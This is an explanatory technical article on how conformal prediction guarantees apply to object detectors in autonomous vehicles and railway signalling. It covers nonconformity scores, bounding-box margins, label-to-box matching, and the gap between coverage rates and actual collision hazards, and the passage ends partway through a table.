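# How nonconformity scores and ground-truth labels decide which perception hazards a conformal guarantee covers

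## What a conformal guarantee about perception says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single prediction with a set of predictions and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. It works with any predictive model, including neural networks that nobody can analyse directly, and assumes very little about the data. It therefore appeals to engineers who build perception systems, the software that turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings of a car, train or robot.

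In perception, the "right answer" is a label that annotators or an automatic procedure recorded as the truth about a scene. The guarantee concerns how often the set contains that label. Whether the vehicle then avoids a collision also depends on other factors, especially the error score and the ground-truth labels that engineers choose before calibration.

### From detector to planner

An object detector takes one image or one laser scan and returns a list of objects. Each entry has a box marking the object's location, a probability for each class on a fixed list (car, pedestrian, cyclist), and usually a confidence that there is an object at all. For camera images, *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) represents the box as four coordinates and takes the most probable class as the prediction. Detectors that use laser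 scans (lidar) return three-dimensional boxes. A detector can list more or fewer objects than are really there.

The planner, the component that chooses a path and speed, works from this list. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, explain that a box with nothing in it can cause needless braking or swerving, and that a badly placed box gives the vehicle the wrong position for a real object. Filtering out doubtful detections helps with empty boxes, but when the filter rejects a correct detection, that car is missing from the planner's list.

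A prediction set gives the planner a region instead of a single box. In practice, this region is often the predicted box plus a margin. Timans and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could avoid collisions by staying outside the region's outer bounds.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the model and to calibrate the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give a short recipe for it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a trained detector estimates the distance to the car ahead, and an engineer has a calibration set of n = 99 further images with recorded distances. The engineer accepts a miscoverage level, α (alpha), of 0.1, which means the prediction set may miss the label in at most 10% of cases.

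1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a candidate label fits the prediction worse. Here it is the absolute difference, in metres, between the estimated distance and the candidate distance.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its recorded label. This gives 99 numbers.
3. Sort them and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.8 metres.
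4. For a new image, keep every candidate label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the detector estimates 24.0 metres, the set runs from 23.2 to 24.8 metres.

We use n + 1 because the new image has a score too, although nobody can compute it without the label. If that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the other 99, it is one of the 90 smallest with probability 90/100 (ignoring ties). This happens exactly when it does not exceed the 90th smallest of the original 99. In general, the coverage, the probability that the set contains the label, lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. In this example it is exactly 90%.

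Under this formula, a stricter guarantee requires more calibration data. With eight calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible distance. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is nine for a 10% miss rate and 999 for a miss rate of one in a thousand.

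The coverage guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector produces large calibration scores and therefore wide sets. The same method works for classification with a different score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the labelled class. The set then contains every class to which the model assigns a high enough probability.

### Exchangeability and averages

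The phrase "as likely as any other to hold each of the 100 ranks" relies on an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. For example, every card in a shuffled deck is equally likely to come last.

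Driving data fit the exchangeability assumption poorly. Consecutive frames show the same car from nearly the same position, and summer recordings from one city follow a different distribution from the next winter's recordings in another. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, faced the first problem when they built a dataset of French railway signals from 41 videos. They kept at least five seconds between detections to avoid repeating the same signal across successive frames.

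Patel and Jung used a related method that chooses a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only for data distributed like the data used to choose the threshold. They counted each recorded sequence, rather than each frame, as one unit because frames from the same recording are not independent. This left far fewer units, and neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two standard driving datasets, had enough to show that the detector met any of the target limits.

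Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new case, which statisticians call marginal coverage. The average over calibration sets matters because an engineer calibrates once and then uses that one system. With 99 independent calibration examples, the long-run coverage of one calibrated system varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a true coverage of 86% would not be very surprising.

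The second average can hide much more. Suppose there are 900 cars and 100 cyclists, and the sets cover 855 of the cars and 45 of the cyclists. Overall coverage is then 90%, as promised, but the sets miss more than half of the cyclists. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple class score described above tends to cover hard subgroups too seldom and easy ones too often. Timans and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution, though a separate guarantee for each object class (class-conditional coverage) is possible.

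### Hazards when the label is missed and when it is covered

The usual safety vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles (ISO, 2022). It covers cases where a vehicle does harm although no part has failed, because the sensors and software work as built but are inadequate for the situation. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole.

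ISO describes a chain of events that can lead to harm. A specific condition of the scene, called the triggering condition, activates a weakness in one element of the system. That element then produces a deficient output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, either alone or together with other deficient outputs. Harm follows only if the circumstances allow it and nobody controls the event in time. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

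For counting purposes, a hazard can be treated as a state in which the positions of the vehicle and its surroundings allow harm to follow, as when the planned path runs through occupied space. A conformal guarantee applies several steps earlier in the chain of events that can lead to a hazard. It limits how often one element's output differs from a label in one chosen way, and the label itself may not match the world. ISO notes that a complete ground truth exists only in simulation, and that what a vehicle or a human driver perceives is an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection" of it. Annotators who work from recorded images and scans are not obviously better placed, and they also leave things out.

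Every hazard occurs either with the label missed or with the label covered, so the probabilities add up:

P(hazard) = P(hazard and label missed) + P(hazard and label covered)

Calibration bounds the first term because a hazard with a missed label can occur only when a label is missed, which has probability at most α. It does not bound the second term, which could be zero or nearly one without changing the calibration procedure or the threshold it returns.

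In a hypothetical example, a vehicle has 1,000 encounters with other road users, 20 of them hazardous, and α = 0.1.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label missed | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Label covered | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The guarantee holds here, but it does not bound three quarters of the hazards, because they occur in covered cases, which far outnumber misses. A miss is still more likely to be hazardous than a covered case (5 in 100 against 15 in 900), so misses are worth worrying about. Most misses are harmless, though. For example, the labelled box of a parked car three lanes away might extend a few centimetres outside its prediction set without affecting the drive. The bound is also very loose, since it would have allowed 100 hazards with a missed label when there were only 20 hazards of any kind.

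Lowering α enlarges the sets, but the guarantee does not ensure that this removes any of the 15 hazards in the bottom row. With α = 0.01, the threshold rises and at most about ten labels in 1,000 fall outside the sets. The effect on the hazards depends on why they occurred. If the vehicle was passing too close to a correctly labelled cyclist, a larger set may push the path outwards and remove the hazard. If the path ran through something that no annotator had marked, a larger set around the neighbouring car helps only by chance.

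But suppose one of the five hazards in the top row came from a planner that braked too late and would have braked just as late with the larger set. Lowering α changes that encounter from "missed" to "covered", so the first term shrinks and the second grows by the same amount, but the cyclist is no safer. Large sets can also cause problems, since a vehicle that treats half the road as occupied will brake for no reason that the driver behind can see.

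The second term can be small if the planner takes every position in the perception set into account. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The perception network returns a set of possible positions, and a "shield", a filter between the controller and the wheels, allows an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. If the set contains the true position, any allowed action is acceptable for that position, so coverage carries over to the choice of action.

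Besides coverage, the shield's guarantee requires that the label be the aircraft's actual state and that the aircraft's motion be known well enough to compute which actions are acceptable. The guarantee the researchers aim for covers one step and assumes perfect perception after that. They write that it would follow easily if the calibration data came from the same distribution as the states the shielded aircraft meets, but the shield itself affects which states those are. A larger prediction set also leaves fewer actions that are acceptable for every state in it, and if none is left, the aircraft is stuck.

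Small risks per step also add up. For an agent that has perfect perception, starts safe and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^steps, where λ is the maximum risk the shield permits in any one action. With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 63%. Conformal calibration gives a rate per frame or per encounter, which needs a similar conversion before anyone can compare it with a rate per journey.

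### Other losses and the choice of score

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to finer measures of error than whether a set misses the label. The user picks a loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the set grows, such as the share of an object's pixels that the set leaves out. Calibration then finds the smallest set size for which the sum of the calibration losses, plus one worst-case loss for the unseen example, is at most α(n + 1). The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, it allows nine misses among the calibration examples, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average share of missed polyp pixels was 0.0987.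 The average would be about the same if the sets left out a tenth of each polyp or missed one polyp in ten entirely. In driving, a loss that counted needless braking would rise as the sets grew, so the guarantee above would not apply to it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers such losses, but its guarantees loosen when adding or removing one example can change the chosen setting a lot.

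The guarantee holds for any score computed from the prediction and the label, because the proof uses only the rank of the new score among the calibration scores. The same method therefore works for distances, boxes, classes and tumour outlines. It also works for useless scores. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score that is pure random noise, which produces a random sample of the possible labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but useless in practice. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues calls the score "the single most important decision" in applying the method, mostly out of concern about sets that are too large or uninformative. For a vehicle, the score also determines which errors make up the misses that the guarantee allows.

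In the distance example, the absolute difference gives an error of a given size the same score whether the car is nearer or farther than estimated. If the detector's errors are symmetric, the ten misses in 100 split into about five cars nearer than the interval and five beyond it, and only the near ones threaten a collision. If the score is instead the estimated distance minus the recorded distance, it is large only when the car is nearer than estimated. The set then includes every distance beyond a lower limit, and coverage is still 90%. All ten misses are now cars nearer than that limit, so the same α permits about twice as many dangerous errors.

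The second score is no worse for this, because setting α = 0.05 brings the dangerous misses back to five in 100, and the guarantee itself now limits them. Under the absolute score, the misses split evenly only because of how this detector behaves. With a detector that tends to overestimate distances, all ten could have been on the near side. Two systems advertised as having 90% coverage may therefore protect against quite different hazards, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

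Conformal calibration can also be applied to quantities other than a detector's output. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies it to the clearance between a candidate path and the positions other road users later take, with whole drive sessions as the calibration units. Errors in predicting those positions affect the score through the clearance, so a mistake about a car that never comes near the path hardly changes the score.

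## Margins around bounding boxes

When the prediction set is a box with a margin on each side, the choice of score affects how wide the margins are for near and distant objects.

### Three scores for a box

An image box has left and right edges at pixel coordinates x_min and x_max, and top and bottom edges at y_min and y_max, with y counted downwards. A hat marks a predicted value, so x̂_min is the predicted left edge and x_min the labelled one. In *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) calibrated boxes around pedestrians with an additive score. This score is the number of pixels by which the label extends beyond the predicted box on each side. A multiplicative score divides that number by the predicted width ŵ or height ĥ.

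| Side | Additive score (pixels) | Multiplicative score (share of the box) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | x̂_min − x_min | (x̂_min − x_min) / ŵ |
| Top | ŷ_min − y_min | (ŷ_min − y_min) / ĥ |
| Right | x_max − x̂_max | (x_max − x̂_max) / ŵ |
| Bottom | y_max − ŷ_max | (y_max − ŷ_max) / ĥ |

A negative score means the predicted edge already lies outside the labelled one. Andéol and colleagues also tested a maximum score, which keeps only the largest of the four numbers.

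Suppose a predicted box runs from 400 to 450 pixels horizontally and from 155 to 330 vertically, while the label runs from 396 to 455 and from 158 to 338. The additive scores for the left, top, right and bottom edges are 4, −3, 5 and 8 pixels, so the bottom edge has the largest score. The multiplicative scores are about 0.08, −0.02, 0.10 and 0.05. The right edge now has the largest score because 5 pixels is 10% of the predicted box's width, while 8 pixels is only about 5% of its height.

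After calibration, an additive margin moves each edge outwards by a fixed number of pixels, and a multiplicative margin moves it by a fixed share of the box's width or height. If a detector usually draws its boxes too large, the margin can be negative, which pulls the edges inwards until coverage falls to the target. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for objects in space, uses a separate positive or negative margin for each side, which corrects boxes that consistently sit too far in one direction. A second network then classifies the contents of the adjusted box. When the box goes to a planner instead, engineers can replace negative margins with zero, which cannot lower the share of labels that fit inside.

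### Four sides at once

Calibrating each side of a bounding box separately at α = 0.1 allows each one to fail in 10% of cases. If no two sides ever fail together, 40% of boxes fail to contain the label. The Bonferroni correction, a standard tool for running several statistical tests at once, allows for this worst case by dividing α by the number of sides. Each side then fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the box contains the label at least 90% of the time.

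With 99 calibration boxes, the threshold for each side moves from the 90th smallest error to the 98th (100 × 0.975 = 97.5, rounded up). The margin therefore depends on the two or three worst errors. A finite threshold now requires at least 39 calibration boxes instead of nine.

Errors on the four sides tend to occur together, since a blurred or half-hidden pedestrian is hard to outline anywhere. This makes Bonferroni margins wider than necessary. The maximum score avoids the problem because it gives each box a single number, and the 90th smallest of these numbers is a large enough margin. With one railway signal detector, Andéol and colleagues measured 96% coverage with Bonferroni and 92% with the maximum, against a 90% target. But the maximum score puts the same margin on all four sides, determined by the side the detector gets most wrong.

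Timans and colleagues use ranks to avoid this problem. They rank the calibration errors on each side separately and give each box its worst rank over the four sides. They then choose a threshold from these worst ranks. If the threshold is 95, each side's margin is the 95th smallest error on that side. The margins can differ between sides, and sides that fail together are no longer counted separately. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, instead fits a copula, which models how the four errors depend on one another. The paper reports smaller regions on popular benchmarks, but only for objects that the detector finds.

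### Outer boxes and two-sided intervals

A predicted box seldom contains the whole label unless it is enlarged. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), only 10.6% of detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes, and additive margins raised this to 92.1%. These margins are one-sided in that they produce an outer box, and a miss occurs only if part of the label extends outside it.

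A two-sided interval uses the absolute error |x̂ − x| for each edge, which gives each edge an inner and an outer limit. The four intervals form a frame, and every labelled edge must lie within it. A label much smaller than the predicted box now counts as a miss, even though the outer box contains all of it. Timans and colleagues suggest that in robotics the inner limits could mark a zone where a gripper can reliably grasp an object.

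For collision avoidance, the inner limit is mostly wasted because harmless errors use up part of α, as they do with the absolute score for distance. The two-sided guarantee still holds for the outer box, since any label inside the frame is also inside its outer edge. But absolute errors are never smaller than signed ones, so the two-sided margins are at least as wide at the same α.

The definition can greatly change the reported coverage. Timans and colleagues tested an ensemble of five detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and used the spread of the five predictions as the uncertainty. Without conformal calibration, the ensemble covered 21% of boxes under the two-sided definition and 49% under the one-sided one. Their simplest calibrated method covered 88% under both, close to the 90% target.

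### From pixels to metres

A planner needs distances in metres. On a flat road, a single camera can estimate them from the bottom edge of a box, where the object touches the ground. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) reports that this kind of geometry beat both neural networks and radar on flat roads. The formula is

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

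Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 m above the road. A box whose bottom edge is 30 pixels below the horizon belongs to an object 1,500/30 = 50 m away. Placing the edge 8 pixels too low reduces the estimate to 1,500/38, or 39 m, and placing it 8 pixels too high raises it to 68 m. At 10 m the bottom edge is 150 pixels below the horizon, and the same 8 pixels change the estimate by only about half a metre. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out such accuracy limits for a single-camera cruise control system in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*.

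One pixel spans 5 cm sideways at a distance of 50 m and 1 cm at 10 m. The table compares an additive 8-pixel margin with a multiplicative 10% margin for a pedestrian 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide.

| | Pedestrian at 50 m | Pedestrian at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted box, width × height | 10 × 35 pixels | 50 × 175 pixels |
| 8 pixels: room on each side | 40 cm | 8 cm |
| 8 pixels: inferred distance | 39.5 m | 9.5 m |
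| 10%: room on each side | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 10%: inferred distance | 44.8 m | 9.0 m |

An additive margin gives the most physical room to the pedestrians who are farthest away. A multiplicative margin gives the same physical room at every distance, but one percentage has to work for every box. If the detector is typically wrong by 8 pixels at any distance, a pedestrian at 50 m needs a margin on each side of 80% of the box's width. At 3 m, where the same pedestrian is 167 pixels wide, that percentage adds 133 pixels on each side.

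This is why de Grancey and colleagues preferred additive margins for pedestrians seen from a car. According to Andéol and colleagues, they reasoned that close pedestrians have large boxes, so multiplicative margins around them would be too large to be useful. The objection is strongest if another program works directly on the image, for example by cropping the box and classifying its contents. But the 133 pixels still correspond to a physical distance of only 40 cm, which is hardly excessive clearance for a pedestrian.

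With this flat-road formula, enlarging a box always shortens the estimated distance, because a lower bottom edge means a nearer object. If the label's bottom edge is where the object meets the road, an outer box that contains the label gives a valid lower bound on the object's distance. This bound also depends on the horizon, which is not part of the label. If braking tips the camera forward by half a degree, the whole scene moves up the image by about 9 pixels, and software that assumes a level camera places the car at about 70 m instead of 50 m. Calibration against labelled boxes does not measure this error.

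A margin that makes an object appear nearer can also make it appear to approach more slowly. Suppose the vehicle is closing on the object at 10 m/s from 50 m, which leaves 5 seconds. With the 8-pixel margin, the inferred distance is 39.5 m, but it shrinks at only about 6.2 m/s, because the fixed margin is a larger part of the distance to the horizon in the image at first than it is later. Software that divides the inferred distance by this speed gets 6.3 seconds. The outer box therefore makes the collision seem later than it is, even though it contains the label in every frame. Computing the speed from the original box avoids this, and so does a multiplicative margin, which reduces distance and speed by the same factor.

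If depth comes from another source, such as lidar, radar or a separate network, enlarging the image box gives no guarantee about depth. A detector could have perfect outer boxes but place every pedestrian 20 m too far away, and its calibration scores would be the same as if the depths were correct. Enlarging the box may even make the depth estimate worse if the software takes the median distance of the lidar points inside it. With a 20-pixel margin around the pedestrian at 10 m, more than half of the enlarged box lies outside the original one, mostly over background, so the median can become the distance to the wall behind the pedestrian. To guarantee depth, engineers need labels and scores that include it, such as three-dimensional boxes in metres.

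### Margins that vary between objects

Additive and multiplicative margins follow fixed rules, but a detector's errors also depend on scene features such as blur and occlusion. Timans and colleagues compared three ways to set the margin. They used detectors trained on COCO and tested them on COCO and two street-scene datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100k. They calibrated six classes separately, including people, cars and trucks. In the full two-step method, a first calibration produces a set of possible classes for the object, and the box then gets the widest margin that any of those classes requires.

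The simplest of the three methods uses one fixed pixel margin per class and side. The ensemble method divides each error by the spread of five detectors' predictions, so margins grow where the detectors disagree. Quantile regression trains extra outputs to predict a low and a high value for each edge, and calibration then shifts both values by a fixed amount. These are the results on BDD100k for two-sided intervals with the Bonferroni correction and a 90% target. Small objects have a box area of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and large objects have one of more than 96 × 96 pixels.

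| Method | Mean interval width | Coverage, all | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51 pixels | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| Quantile regression | 52 pixels | 90.9% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Ensemble | 64 pixels | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |

All three methods meet the target overall, but they miss different objects. The fixed margins almost never missed small objects but missed nearly a quarter of large ones. With the camera in the example above, the rear of a car counts as large within about 17 m and as small beyond about 51 m, so the large objects are the close ones. Missing close objects more often is a serious drawback of the additive margins that suited de Grancey and colleagues. The ensemble corrected this, but its intervals were 24% wider and it requires running five detectors.

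Not all misses on large objects are dangerous. A fixed interval extends about 26 pixels either side of the predicted edge, or about 26 cm at 10 m. A miss at that distance means that at least one edge was off by more than this, but the true edge may lie inside the predicted box, which is harmless for collision avoidance.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) needed only one detector to vary the margins. They trained it to output a variance along with each coordinate, and scaled the margins by this estimated uncertainty. Besides coverage, they report the intersection over union (IoU) of the label and the outer box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they occupy together. They also report the interval score, which adds the width of each interval to a penalty for edges that fall outside it, so lower is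 better. At α = 0.1, each pixel outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 pixels of width.

The experiments used the driving datasets KITTI, BDD and CODA, with 100 random splits into 80% calibration and 20% test data. The table shows the change from fixed to scaled margins.

| Dataset | Coverage | IoU | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% to 72% | 75.0% to 80.4% | 18% lower |
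| BDD | 74% to 72% | 43.2% to 46.2% | 8% lower |
| CODA | 72% to 70% | 44.8% to 50.6% | 11% lower |

Coverage is well below 90% because the α of 0.1 applies to each side of a box, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60%. Coverage also fell by two or three points on every dataset, which partly explains why the smaller boxes have a higher IoU, although the abstract describes the gains as coming "without sacrificing coverage".

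The KITTI results with α = 0.05 per side and the two-step method give a better comparison. Fixed and scaled margins both covered 88% of boxes, but scaling raised IoU from 59.0% to 70.2% and reduced the interval score by 39%. The abstract lists these gains as "up to 19%", which is the relative increase in IoU, and 39%.

The CODA result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than it may seem. The detector was trained on BDD images, but the margins were calibrated on CODA images, so the calibration data still matched the test data. It is also hard to tell how many of the misses matter for safety, because Ries and colleagues describe coverage as containing the whole label box, but their formula also counts a miss when a labelled edge lies inside the inner limit.

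Another approach learns the score itself. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) computes it from 13 features of each detection, including confidence, size and distance from the image border. This cut the average interval from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% coverage and added about 3.5 milliseconds per frame. In the example, it would reduce the interval at 50 m from about 5 m to 2.5 m.

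All of these methods give narrow margins to objects detected with high confidence. If a high-confidence detection is wrong, the margin is narrow where the planner needs a wide one. A guarantee of average coverage does not rule this out.

### The cost of wide margins

A margin that is too wide can create a phantom obstacle, an apparent blockage where the road is free. Suppose the ego vehicle (the one carrying the sensors) and another car are each 1.8 m wide and drive in the middle of neighbouring 3.5 m lanes, which leaves 1.7 m between their sides. The fixed method used a margin of about 26 pixels on BDD100k. With a 26-pixel margin and the example camera, the other car's outer box reaches into the ego vehicle's path at any distance beyond 65 m, which is just over two seconds away at 30 m/s. A planner that requires a clear path would brake.

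Stricter guarantees make the boxes fit less tightly. In the two-step test on KITTI by Ries and colleagues, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 per side raised the coverage of fixed margins from 77% to 88% but lowered IoU from 68% to 59%. For a box that contains its label, an IoU of 59% means about two fifths of the box lies outside the label.

The usual reply is that an outer box makes the safer error, since hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, point out that any part of an object outside its box looks like empty space to the planner, which may drive into it. Some phantom obstacles also disappear as the car gets closer. At 30 m the 26-pixel margin spans only 78 cm and the lane is clear again, so a planner that eases off the accelerator instead of braking hard loses little.

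This reply works well for a single object on an open road. In traffic, the margins around two parked cars can close a gap that is wide enough to drive through, and a vehicle that swerves away from a phantom obstacle may move towards a real one. An outer box adds caution only about the object inside it. It is a sensible default for keeping clear of objects, but the width of the margin still needs its own justification.

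Planners often already keep a fixed buffer around every object, and counting that buffer towards the margin means the bounding box can be enlarged less. Schuster and colleagues calculate that a buffer of X metres on each side of an object W metres wide lowers the required enlargement factor by 2X/W. They find that a box with an IoU of at least 0.7 has to become 1.86 times as wide to cover its label in the worst case. With a half-metre buffer, a factor of 1.36 is enough for a car 2 m wide. The same buffer reduces the factor less for a wider vehicle, so engineers have to do the calculation for the widest object of each type.

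The same subtraction works for a conformal margin once it is converted to metres. At 50 m, a 26-pixel margin is 1.3 m, and a half-metre buffer can cover part of that. But if the buffer was meant for steering errors or a pedestrian's next step, any part used for box errors is no longer available for those.

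## Which objects the guarantee counts

All the margins described so far enlarge boxes that the detector has drawn. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, there is nothing to enlarge, and in the most common form of the method, that pedestrian does not count as a miss. Whether undetected objects count depends on how engineers pair labels with predicted boxes and how they average the errors.

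### Pairing labels with boxes

A nonconformity score compares one label with one prediction, but each image has two lists of boxes, one from the annotators and one from the detector. The lists can differ in length and have no common order, so engineers need a rule for pairing their entries. Suppose annotators marked pedestrians A, B and C, and the detector returned four boxes. A typical procedure runs as follows.

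1. Drop every box with a confidence below a fixed threshold, say 0.3. The fourth box, which lies on pedestrian C with a confidence of 0.2, disappears here.
2. Compute the overlap (IoU) of each label with each remaining box. A overlaps the first box at 0.8 and B overlaps the second at 0.5. The third box is on a signpost and overlaps C at 0.1.
3. Pair the two lists so that the total overlap is as large as possible and no box has two partners. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to do this.
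4. Discard pairs with an overlap below a second threshold, again 0.3 here. C loses its partner.
5. Compute the score of each remaining pair. A and B each add one number to the calibration scores, and C adds none.

The resulting margin reflects errors on pedestrians like A and B. The 90% guarantee therefore covers only true positives, the labelled objects that the detector found. Andéol and colleagues state this restriction in their study of French railway signals, and it also applies to the two-step method of Timans and colleagues.

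Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector finds 800 of them. If the enlarged boxes contain 90% of those 800, then 720 pedestrians are inside a box, 80 stick out of one and 200 have no box. The guarantee holds, although 28% of the pedestrians are not fully covered.

A stricter overlap threshold in step 4 also shrinks the margin, because it removes the worst-placed boxes from the calibration data and so lowers the scores. On the road there are no labels to match boxes against, so the planner still receives those badly placed boxes, with a margin calculated from better ones, as well as the box on the signpost.

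### Railway signals without a box

The railway study shows that a small margin can be misleading. Andéol and colleagues used 3,414 images containing 3,508 labelled signals and set α to 0.1. They tested three pretrained detectors (YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet), then fine-tuned the first two on railway images. The confidence and overlap thresholds were both 0.3.

They compared the box-level guarantee with three image-level guarantees, where the label is the whole set of signals in an image. The image-level guarantees do not pair individual boxes with signals, so a signal counts as covered if the enlarged boxes together contain it. The strictest, based on the Hausdorff distance, requires that in 90% of images the boxes entirely cover at least 75% of the signals. The other two use conformal risk control to keep the expected value of a loss at or below 10%. The box-wise recall loss is the share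 of an image's signals that the boxes do not entirely cover, and the pixel-wise recall loss is the average share of each signal's area that they leave out.

The table gives the average enlargement of a box's sides for additive margins. The box-level figures use the maximum score. Average precision summarises how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, and higher is better.

| Detector | Average precision | Box level | Image level, Hausdorff | Image level, box-wise | Image level, pixel-wise |
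|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 0.36 | 1.33 | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, further trained | 0.42 | 1.61 | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

Of the pretrained detectors, YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision but also the smallest box-level margin. The few boxes it returned were accurate. Choosing the detector with the smallest box-level margin would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at finding signals.

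At image level, no margin was large enough for pretrained YOLOv5m or DETR. An image with a signal but no predicted box has a loss of 1 however large the margin is. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 0.1, the losses may add up to at most 190.5 (0.1 × 1,915, minus 1 for the unseen image). If 191 images have a signal but no predicted box, even an infinite margin can't meet the target.

Further training made the target reachable for YOLOv5m, but its boxes had to become about 13 times as wide and high to satisfy the box-wise loss. A signal 20 pixels wide would then get a box 260 pixels wide, a fifth of the image's width. The margins grow this much because a box around one signal has to stretch until it also covers another signal that the detector missed. Such a box would hardly help a later program that has to read the missed signal's colour from it.

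Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reviewed conformal methods for detection and found only two ways for a guarantee to account for missed objects. One is to enlarge the existing boxes until they cover the missed objects, which fails when an image has no boxes. The other is to calibrate the confidence threshold so that more boxes pass it.

### Calibrating the confidence threshold as well

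*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its method, SeqCRC, sets three numbers one after another.

1. **Confidence.** Find the highest confidence threshold at which the detector still returns enough boxes, with an expected loss of at most 0.02.
2. **Localisation.** Pair every labelled object with one of the remaining boxes, and find the smallest margin for which the expected localisation loss is at most 0.05.
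3. **Classification.** With the same kind of pairing, find the smallest lists of classes that leave out the labelled class for at most 5% of objects on average.

Together, the last two steps keep the expected maximum of their two losses at or below 10%. All three steps use the same 2,500 calibration images from COCO, which could break the guarantee. To prevent this, the method calibrates the margins and class lists at a slightly stricter confidence threshold than the one it uses on new images. A new image then usually has at least as many boxes to choose from as the calibration assumed.

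Adding boxes can also increase the localisation loss. When the threshold drops and a new box appears, the matching rule may reassign a label to it even if the old box fitted the label better. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as boxes are added, so Andéol and colleagues replace the loss with the smallest upper bound that meets this requirement, which makes the margins somewhat larger.

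The first step counts boxes without checking where they are. The strict loss is 1 if the detector returns fewer boxes than there are labels, and 0 otherwise. The milder loss is the shortage as a fraction of the labels, so three boxes for five labels give a loss of 0.4. If the detector puts five boxes on shop windows and none on the five pedestrians in front of them, both losses are zero. With DETR, this step kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image under the strict loss and 18.9 under the milder one.

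The localisation step can catch this mistake, because each pedestrian must then be matched to a box, and the margin has to stretch from a box on a shop window to the pedestrian. Unlike in the box-level method, every label has a match as long as the image has at least one box. If the image has none, the loss is 1. Andéol and colleagues write that ignoring location in the first step caused no trouble with their detectors and data, but that it might elsewhere. They also propose, but did not test, losses that require a box close to each label.

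### How the matching rule changes the sets

The results depended heavily on which prediction was matched to each label. Andéol and colleagues compared four matching rules with DETR at a total error level of 0.1. For each rule, the table gives the best result across the other settings.

| Matching rule | Enlargement of a box's sides | Classes per list |
|---|---|---|
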